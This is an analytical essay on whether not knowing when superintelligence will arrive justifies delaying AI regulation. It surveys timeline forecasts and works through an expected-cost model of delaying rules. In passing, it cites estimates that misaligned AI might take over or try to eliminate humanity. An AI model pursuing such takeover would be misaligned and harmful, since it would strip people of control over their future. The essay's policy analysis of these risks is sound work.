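# Does not knowing when superintelligence will arrive justify delaying AI regulation?

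## What exactly is in dispute?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, and forecasters disagree by decades about when somebody will. Governments have to decide in the meantime whether to write rules for it. Some people think the rules should wait until the date is clearer, while others think an unknown date is itself a reason to adopt some rules now.

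The dispute is one case of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". As *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) explains it, regulating too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for more evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

### Superintelligence, AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, however it is built. Writers use all three terms loosely, and the date in a forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey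 of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Such gaps arise partly because forecasters are predicting different events. A company first develops a system with some ability, then products with that ability come into wide use, and later the effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across manufacturing, though software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. For safety rules, the date when a company first develops the ability matters most, because a dangerous ability can do damage before anyone sells it widely. A system could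 also be dangerous in biology or hacking without meeting any definition of AGI.

Defining the terms more clearly does not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. The terms are still useful even though their boundaries are vague. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the air above it. Hikers cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they were still sensible to rope themselves together for the walk through it.

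A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. An informative one gives a probability for each year. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and many people took the title for a firm prediction. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because if the probability peaks early and then declines over decades, most of it falls after the peak.

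In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a member of that group, puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that going from AGI to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields takes less than a year, a 50% chance that it takes less than four years, and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten.

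### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long asked how far anyone can rely on such percentages. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn this year, but it knows from past fires roughly how many will, and can set premiums accordingly. Knight therefore held that the measurable kind is in effect no uncertainty at all. Alexander's percentages are judgements informed by trends, and nobody can check them against a similar record because superintelligence has none.

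Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the people with a stake do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. All three apply to the arrival of superintelligence. Some forecasters extrapolate from computing power and others from the slow spread of earlier technologies, their probabilities differ, and people disagree about how to weigh the lives superintelligence might save against those it might end. In such situations, RAND recommends looking for policies that would work well across a wide range of futures, rather than predicting first and acting second.

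### The argument for acting and the argument for waiting

A common version of the argument for acting uses three dates a decade apart:

1. Superintelligence could arrive in 2027, 2037 or 2047, and each date is credible.
2. Its arrival could do grave and irreversible harm.
3. Useful rules take time to build.
4. Some rules are cheap.
5. So governments should adopt some regulation now.

The survey median for when machines will beat humans at every task is 2047, but some respectable people still defend 2027, even though it is next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, but that many sceptics remain. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that not knowing the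 date is different from knowing that it is far off. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving supports the harm premise. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. On timing, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists remedies that work only if people start on them before AI progress speeds up sharply, such as agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, proposes measures that would keep governments able to restrain AI development later, and judges their cost today to be relatively small.

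The argument for waiting is shorter:

1. Early rules are costly and likely to be wrong.
2. Knowledge about AI is growing.
3. Governments can add rules later.
4. So governments should wait.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects statements of this view and answers them. One comes from a 2024 proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which holds that if policymakers want highly committal policy, the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence. That demand is narrower than "wait", since it leaves room for rules that commit a government to very little, such as a duty to report test results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* disputes the premise about growing knowledge, arguing that some of the evidence people are waiting for will be harder to gather without transparency rules, so postponing those rules for lack of evidence is self-defeating.

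The argument for acting now depends most on the premise that useful rules take time. If a government could pass and enforce a good rule in a week, not knowing the date would be no reason to start early. The argument for waiting depends most on the premise that governments can add rules later. These premises can both be true. A rule that takes three years to build is still ready in time if clear warning comes five years ahead. The choice therefore depends on whether the warning period is longer than the lead time, which is the time between deciding to make a rule and the rule taking effect.

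Relying on the earliest arrival date weakens the argument for starting a slow rule now. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, a rule that takes three years to put in place is already too late, and only measures that take effect within months would help. The case for starting that rule now is strongest if superintelligence arrives in the early 2030s, when waiting a few years would make the rule too late but starting now would not.

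### The mayor and the volcano

Ord describes two mistakes he thinks are all too common among policymakers. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor understands the forecast but, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, plans as if it will.

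Industry also uses convenient timelines. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a double framing in which AGI is imminent, and so requires swift investment and little state intervention, but is also uncertain and perhaps decades away. Here the *near* date is used to support less regulation, which suggests that a forecast alone does not determine the right policy.

The other mistake Ord identifies is waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until events are upon us and only knee-jerk responses are left, so deciding to wait would amount to choosing one of the bluntest options available. A defender of waiting can dispute this prediction about how the evidence will come in.

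"The date is unknown, so act" is no better an inference than "the date is unknown, so wait". The 20% chance of an eruption does not by itself justify the mayor's evacuation plan, since someone could cite the same 20% to argue for abandoning the town for good this afternoon. The plan makes sense because it costs little, takes weeks to prepare and is useless if work on it begins once the lava is flowing. The argument for acting therefore needs its premises about costs and lead times. People who drop them are often making the first mistake Ord describes in reverse, by settling on 2027 because that date suits them. Ord himself worries that some people already working on AI safety have gone past hedging against an early arrival and are betting on it.

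The premise about costs is open to serious challenge. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might save many of them, so people would die because of a delay. Using models that count only the interests of existing people, Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Many people will reject that way of counting. But the objection applies to any rule that would delay superintelligence, and supporters of such a rule have to answer it with a claim about costs and benefits, not by pointing out that the arrival date is unknown. The objection has almost no force against a reporting duty that delays nothing.

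### When, how dangerous, and which rules

Debates about the date often smuggle in two other questions: how dangerous superintelligence will be, and which rules would help.

Someone certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2034 could still hold any of several views about how dangerous it will be. Irving puts the danger at about 50%. Alexander gives a 20% chance, at current levels of safety effort, that the first AIs able to overpower humanity will want to eliminate it, and 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage. Irving and Alexander are estimating somewhat different events, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The danger may depend partly on the date, though, since a later one may leave more time for safety research. Alexander thinks a very good safety team with ample computing power and years to work would lower the chance of disaster by 20 percentage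 points, compared with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

Which rules would help is a separate question. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, notes that a modern model built from scratch cost upwards of $100 million, yet one team built Vicuna on top of a publicly available model for $300 and claimed that it performed not far below the leading models of the day. A rule aimed at a few large firms can work if the expensive approach prevails, because those firms will make the important systems, but it will miss most developers if the cheap approach prevails.

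Macgillivray, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, concluded that governments should not postpone policy but should avoid rules that depend on one prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. His model is the fuel-efficiency law of 1975. Congress set targets without knowing whether carmakers could meet them and left the methods to industry and the Department of Transportation. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022, although the standards did not change from 1985 to 2011.

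The premise that early rules are likely to be wrong is about which rules would help. A government that learned tomorrow that superintelligence will arrive in March 2034 would still not know which rules to adopt. So the best reason for waiting has little to do with the date, and anyone who proposes waiting should say which of the three questions they expect to answer by waiting.

### What "regulation" covers

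People on both sides say "regulation" as if it named one thing. The measures on offer differ enormously in how much they stop a developer from doing:

| Measure | What it requires | What developers may still build |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Developers tell a regulator about large training runs, test results and serious incidents | Anything |
| Testing and audits | Outsiders examine systems and safety practices | Anything, unless the rule attaches consequences to a bad result |
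| Tracking of computing power | Owners of large data centres disclose what they have and how they use it | Anything |
| Licensing | Developers get permission before they build or release systems above a threshold | What the regulator approves |
| Slowdown | Developers keep to a limit on how fast abilities grow | Stronger systems, but later |
| Ban | Nobody builds superintelligence | Systems below the line |

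Real proposals combine these. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposes an international agency and the tracking of computing power and energy use. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before countries made them law, and models below a significant capability threshold would be spared burdens such as licences and audits. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further, with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) goes furthest, calling for prohibition now, without waiting for another warning shot.

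The premises of the argument for acting support only the conclusion that governments should adopt *some* regulation, and a single well-designed reporting requirement would be enough. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still reject the ban Miotti defends, because a ban has significant downsides and justifying it requires a claim about how large the danger is, which the argument doesn't make.

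## How wide is the range of credible dates?

The argument for acting assumes that 2027, 2037 and 2047 are all credible dates for superintelligence. Forecasts made in 2026 span at least that range. Several well-informed people think superintelligence could easily arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

### The short forecasts of November 2026

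The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tracks two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which makes it roughly a superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think an SAR will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

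Their main reason was a November report by the evaluation group METR on how fast Anthropic is progressing. They worked out from it that AI's own contribution now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, then used several methods to extrapolate to an SAR. If AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research is worth doing, keeps improving at the recent rate, an SAR arrives around July or September 2027. Extending the trend in workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over gives late 2027. Their full forecasting model, restricted to simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

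The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of their data comes from one company. The model's recent record also raises doubts. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for what went wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who used to head the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He finds the outlook dire even though he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive that soon.

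Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Patel grants that AI is much better at settling well-posed questions than at finding deep new ones. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains better models and can test that by experiment.

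Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### Sceptics and surveys

The economy-wide effects that the short forecasts imply are hard to reconcile with many people's experience of AI at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI every day in his job and sees no such effects. Patel concedes that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and says this is why they have not automated white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than an ordinary office job.

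Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges the next step. He largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but they concern the automation of AI research, and people with long timelines usually dispute that automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence. To surpass doctors or engineers, an AI may need data from medicine or engineering that somebody has to go out and collect, however fast the company's internal research runs. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but admits that he has not thought about it enough to argue the case. He is still right that METR's report gives someone who believed in the bottleneck before November no reason to stop believing in it.

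Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that there will soon be a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI on a fixed stock of computing power, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely far apart, and that either one was high enough to require a plan.

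Erdil would not have counted as a sceptic ten years ago. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that "long" timelines have become remarkably short. As Ord retells it in his essay for Forethought, a short timeline before ChatGPT meant ten to twenty years, while a long one meant no sign of AGI for at least thirty years, so that work on controlling it was premature. Many people who defend long timelines today expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, so most of the current dispute is among people whose timelines would once have been called short.

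Larger groups give later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), the panel's definition of AGI is AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The forecast is for the year in which more than half the panel agree that such AI exists, so the date could be later if they are slow to recognize it. The panel's answers, given in April and May, also predate the results that led Patel and Christiano to change their forecasts.

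The survey of AI researchers with the 2047 median is older still. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented work at the leading AI conferences to estimate when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the journal version appeared in October 2025, the answers are best read as a record of what researchers believed in the year after ChatGPT came out.

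| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range 2027 to after 2050 |
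| Ord, spring 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range 2029 to 2126 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2047; 80% range from years to centuries |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, once most of the panel agree it exists | Median 2050 |

### How to read a lopsided forecast

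An 80% range runs from the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they see a 90% chance. The forecaster still sees a one-in-five chance that arrival will fall outside the range.

These ranges are lopsided, because superintelligence cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time. The mode, median and mean of a lopsided range can therefore be quite different dates. Suppose a forecast has ten equally likely arrival dates: 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2036, 2045, 2060 and 2100. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, with half the dates on each side, is 2031. The mean is between 2041 and 2042. If the last date changes from 2100 to 2200, the mean rises by ten years, while the mode and median do not change. If there is any chance that superintelligence never arrives, there is no finite mean, which is a good reason for forecasters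 to avoid using it.

Kokotajlo's distribution from the spring peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by then. A newspaper could accurately report 2028 as his most likely year, and readers would conclude that he expected AI to reach that level by then, when he thought it probably wouldn't. His median of 2030 is not much better as a summary, because most people would take it to mean "between 2029 and 2031".

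The same forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord warns against planning only for the next term, even though it has the largest share, because that would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability, including the case that leaves the least time to prepare. He imagines a sensible policymaker concluding from all this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is pretty close to right, though it understates the information in the forecast.

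Ord's own distribution is flatter, with about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century. By transformative AI he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Anyone with a forecast like his can truthfully say either that AI may transform the world in just a few years or that it will more likely take ten or twenty. People worried about catastrophe tend to say the first and more conservative people the second, and Ord suspects that this causes a substantial amount of the disagreement about timelines.

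Naming a single year also causes problems after that year has passed. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints about *AI 2027* next year. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will be some evidence against forecasters who gave that year high odds, but very little against Ord's or Christiano's forecasts.

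### Forecasts have moved both ways

For about five years from 2020, almost all movement in forecasts was towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. Sarma and colleagues note that this happened even on questions that require the AI to be skilled with robots as well as with words and code. They report that, as of early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Researchers are unlikely to have learned that much about the next century in twelve months, so respondents probably had only a faint idea of the date in either year.

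Some prominent forecasts then got longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves AI, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario. By the end of 2025, his median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, which is a lower bar than an SAR. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

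The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of *AI 2027*, took the later dates as vindication. He had a point that winter, since progress had been slower than in the scenario. But the dates did not keep getting later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 back to mid-2028. By July the estimate of 65% had risen to about 75%. In August he gave even odds of an SAR before 2029, and in November he and his colleagues returned to 2027.

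A government that planned around the median forecast in 2026 could have started work on a rule too late. Suppose that in January it wanted a rule in force before the arrival of an Automated Coder, and that the rule would take three years to build. With a median of late 2029, officials could have put off the work for most of the year. By November, the same forecasters thought that the more demanding SAR would probably arrive during 2027, so a rule started that late would be about two years overdue. If the government had then rushed, it might have had to slow down again after the next update. Relative to their width, the 80% ranges moved much less than the medians did. For example, Kokotajlo's median in the spring was 2030, but his range already included 2027.

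### Why the range stays wide

Some of the spread comes from how the questions are defined and worded. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition, so, as Lee complains, it is unclear how anyone could mark it right or wrong a year from now. Even when the event is defined, Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the question can shift researchers' answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Mowshowitz adds another event that a timeline may refer to, the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point is the real deadline for regulators, and it could pass before anyone notices.

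Better definitions would still leave most of the uncertainty in place. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, roughly half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if a government knew which expert to trust, about half the spread would remain.

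Forecasters of AGI also have no resolved forecasts to learn from, as Sarma and colleagues point out. People can check forecasts of smaller steps, and lately most of those have been too slow. The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so in about a year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

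This record is a reason to shift some weight towards earlier dates and to distrust the late medians of groups that have repeatedly been surprised. It is a weaker reason to accept 2027. Todd scored steps on which AI companies were already making fast progress, whereas Tadepalli's objection concerns a step that nobody has yet taken. Someone could have been right about every benchmark since 2024 and still be badly wrong about how long the last part will take. The timeline in *AI 2027* also ran well ahead of events until this autumn.

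The tools for measuring AI progress are also poor. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into training data. A popular alternative measures how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI can finish. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relied on this measure before looking for a better one. They came to doubt whether finishing tasks of any length would show that AI could replace a company's engineers. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend in task length will bend upwards, and the dates they predict depend heavily on the answer.

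Other methods avoid this problem but have another. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power the human brain uses and predict AGI for when developers have that much. Others extrapolate the growth of AI companies' revenue. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), leading companies' revenue starts at around $20 billion a year and grows about 4.1-fold annually, reaching $100 trillion, close to the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but concedes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

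Forecasts can also change what they predict, a problem that Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of current methods. A prediction that superintelligence is near may attract investment and bring it nearer. It may also frighten governments into slowing development. Lifland and colleagues hope for this, and they published their November forecast with a call to pause or substantially slow the leading companies. Their dates, like Christiano's, assume no such slowdown. If development does slow and superintelligence has not arrived by 2028, we won't be able to tell from the date alone whether the forecasters were wrong or governments acted on their warning.

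## What does a delay cost when the date is unknown?

Delaying a rule by a year matters only if superintelligence arrives in the year between the date the rule would have taken effect and the date it does. The risk from the delay therefore depends on the probability of arrival in that year, whereas debates about whether superintelligence is "near" or "far" often concern other years.

### The cost of one year

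Suppose a government starts work on a rule at the beginning of year t. The rule has a lead time of L years, so it takes effect at the beginning of year t + L. Starting one year later delays the rule by one year, which matters only if superintelligence arrives during year t + L. If superintelligence arrives before then, the rule is too late either way, and if it arrives after that year, the rule is in time either way. Let f(t + L) be the probability that superintelligence arrives during year t + L.

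Arrival may turn out well, so the next number is q, the chance that it brings grave harm. H is the size of that harm in dollars, and e is the share of it that the rule would avert. On average, then, starting a year later loses:

f(t + L) × q × e × H

Waiting has benefits too. The government saves C, the cost of having the rule for one year, and gains V, the value of what it learns in the meantime. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, takes the idea behind V from finance: regulators who hold their authority in reserve have a "real option", which they can use later with better information. Delay pays only if:

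C + V > f(t + L) × q × e × H

The share e is easy to overstate because it covers only what the new rule adds to existing law, and Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI. It can also be negative. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly restrictive regulation may drive AI development to jurisdictions with less oversight. If the most dangerous work moves there, the rule may increase the expected harm, and then a larger H makes the rule worse. The paper also warns that such regulation may delay AI's benefits, but that loss belongs in C.

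L may not be fixed either. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a supporter of early rules has to believe, among other things, that policymakers will remain indifferent while the danger emerges, probably over 6 to 18 months. If they would instead legislate urgently, a warning during the year of delay would let them make up some of the lost time, reducing the loss.

### Working it through with a forecast

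Kokotajlo's forecast from spring 2026 suits this calculation because Forethought published it divided by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. (Its milestone, AI that matches top experts, falls a little short of superintelligence, but it will do.)

A rule with a two-year lead time takes effect in January 2029, as the next term begins, if the government starts in January 2027. The probability that superintelligence arrives after that date is 72%. If the government starts in January 2031, the rule takes effect in January 2033, and the probability falls to 37%. The four-year delay therefore lowers the chance that the rule is in place in time by 35 percentage points. The 28% probability of arrival in the current term doesn't affect this difference, because the rule would be too late in either case.

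Pricing the 35 points requires values for q, e and H. These illustrative values were chosen to be modest and easy to multiply: a 10% chance of grave harm (q), a rule that averts 5% of it (e), and harm of $100 trillion (H), about one year's output of the world economy. Such a rule would cut the chance of grave harm from 10% to 9.5%. Each percentage point of arrival probability is then worth $5 billion, so the four-year delay costs $175 billion, or about $44 billion a year. Delay is worthwhile only if the rule's annual cost and the value of what the government learns together exceed that.

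The first two of the four years of delay cost more than the last two. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so at least 22 of the 35 points fall in 2029 and 2030. Delay therefore costs an average of at least $55 billion a year in the first two years and at most about $33 billion a year in the last two.

For a sceptic who puts only a 5% probability on the same four years, the delay costs $25 billion, or about $6 billion a year. Ord's forecast is in between. Interpolating from the dates he gives yields a probability of roughly 18%, which makes the delay cost about $90 billion, or a little over $22 billion a year.

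These are probabilities as seen from 2026, and a government that waits has to recalculate them as time passes. If no such AI had arrived by January 2029, the 35% for the next term would rise to about 49%, because the earlier dates would have been ruled out. Years without such an AI make further delay less risky only if they also lead forecasters to move probability to much later dates.

### The inputs that matter more than the date

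Kokotajlo and the sceptic differ by a factor of seven on the probability of arrival in those four years. Estimates of the other inputs vary much more. For q, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists a 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example, a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures describe somewhat different events, but the choice among them can change the answer fifteenfold.

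The same worked example provides a value for e. A strong regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That averts 47% of the expected harm, more than nine times the illustrative 5%. If we use both of the AI Futures Project's figures, each year of delay costs about $3 trillion under Kokotajlo's forecast and more than $400 billion under the sceptic's. A regime that strong, which Gan models as a year-long pause, would also cost far more than a duty to report test results.

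H could be larger still. $100 trillion is about $12,000 per person alive, which is far too low a value for human extinction. At $1 million a life, H would be around $8 quadrillion, and every result above would be eighty times larger.

This shows a weakness in the method. If H is large enough, almost any rule passes the test as long as its supporters can claim that e is slightly above zero. The result then depends entirely on e, for which there is very little evidence. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured it for a month of reporting or auditing either.

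It is therefore more useful to calculate how effective a rule would have to be for delaying it to be a mistake. The table keeps q at 10% and H at $100 trillion, and shows the share of the harm that a two-year rule would have to avert to justify starting in January 2027 instead of 2031.

| Forecast | If C + V is $1 billion a year | If C + V is $10 billion a year | If C + V is $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
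| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Ord, spring 2026 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 0.8% | 8% | 40% |

Light rules fit best in the first column. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those already enacted by California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If C + V for a national version were $1 billion a year, even the sceptic would need to believe only that it averts about 1% of the harm. A reporting duty would not necessarily meet even that low threshold, because a report averts harm only if somebody reads it and has the power and the will to act.

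The date matters a great deal in the last column. A rule that averts a tenth of the harm would be worth starting now under Kokotajlo's forecast, a close call under Ord's and a clear mistake under the sceptic's. So people who disagree about timelines can often agree on cheap rules but have good reason to disagree about expensive ones.

### Three dates, ten years apart

The argument for acting uses three dates, 2027, 2037 and 2047. If these were the only years in which superintelligence could arrive, they would support waiting. Suppose a rule takes two years to take effect. If the government starts in January 2027, the rule takes effect in January 2029, too late for 2027 but before 2037 and 2047. If the government starts in January 2034 instead, the rule takes effect in January 2036, still before 2037 and 2047. The seven-year delay loses no protection, because f(t + L) is zero throughout it,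 and the government avoids seven years of C and learns whatever there was to learn in that time.

The three dates stand for a continuous range, and the case for starting a two-year rule now depends on the years they leave out, above all 2029 to 2032. Anyone who uses the argument should say how likely they think superintelligence is to arrive in those years. An opponent who accepts all three dates but thinks arrival in the early 2030s is unlikely can consistently want to wait.

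The argument also works better for measures with other lead times. Suppose each of the three dates is equally likely, and a measure takes six months. A government that starts in January 2027 has the measure in force by July, in time for an arrival late that year. A year's delay would miss that date, which has a one-in-three chance, and at the illustrative values this costs about $167 billion. A year's delay also matters for a capacity that takes ten years to build, because work has to start in January 2027 to finish in time for an arrival in 2037.

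The forecasts of November 2026 are a reason to focus more on the fast measures. If work began next month on a rule that takes two years to put in place, the rule would miss all of the 35 to 65% probability that Lifland and colleagues give to arrival before 2028, plus whatever probability falls in 2028. Forecasts of earlier arrival can reduce the cost of postponing such a slow rule, because they move probability from the years that the delay affects to years that the rule would miss anyway. They increase the cost of postponing a measure with a six-month lead time. If 30 percentage points of probability fall between July 2027 and July 2028, a one-year delay to that measure costs $150 billion at the same illustrative values.

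Some measures could be that fast. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that the American government could already require companies to slow down, with essentially no further preparation and little setup time. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the leading models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Its preferred option, a cap on risk enforced by outside assessors, needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently. The quickest strong measure is thus also the bluntest, with a large C, and one reason to prepare is to have a better one available.

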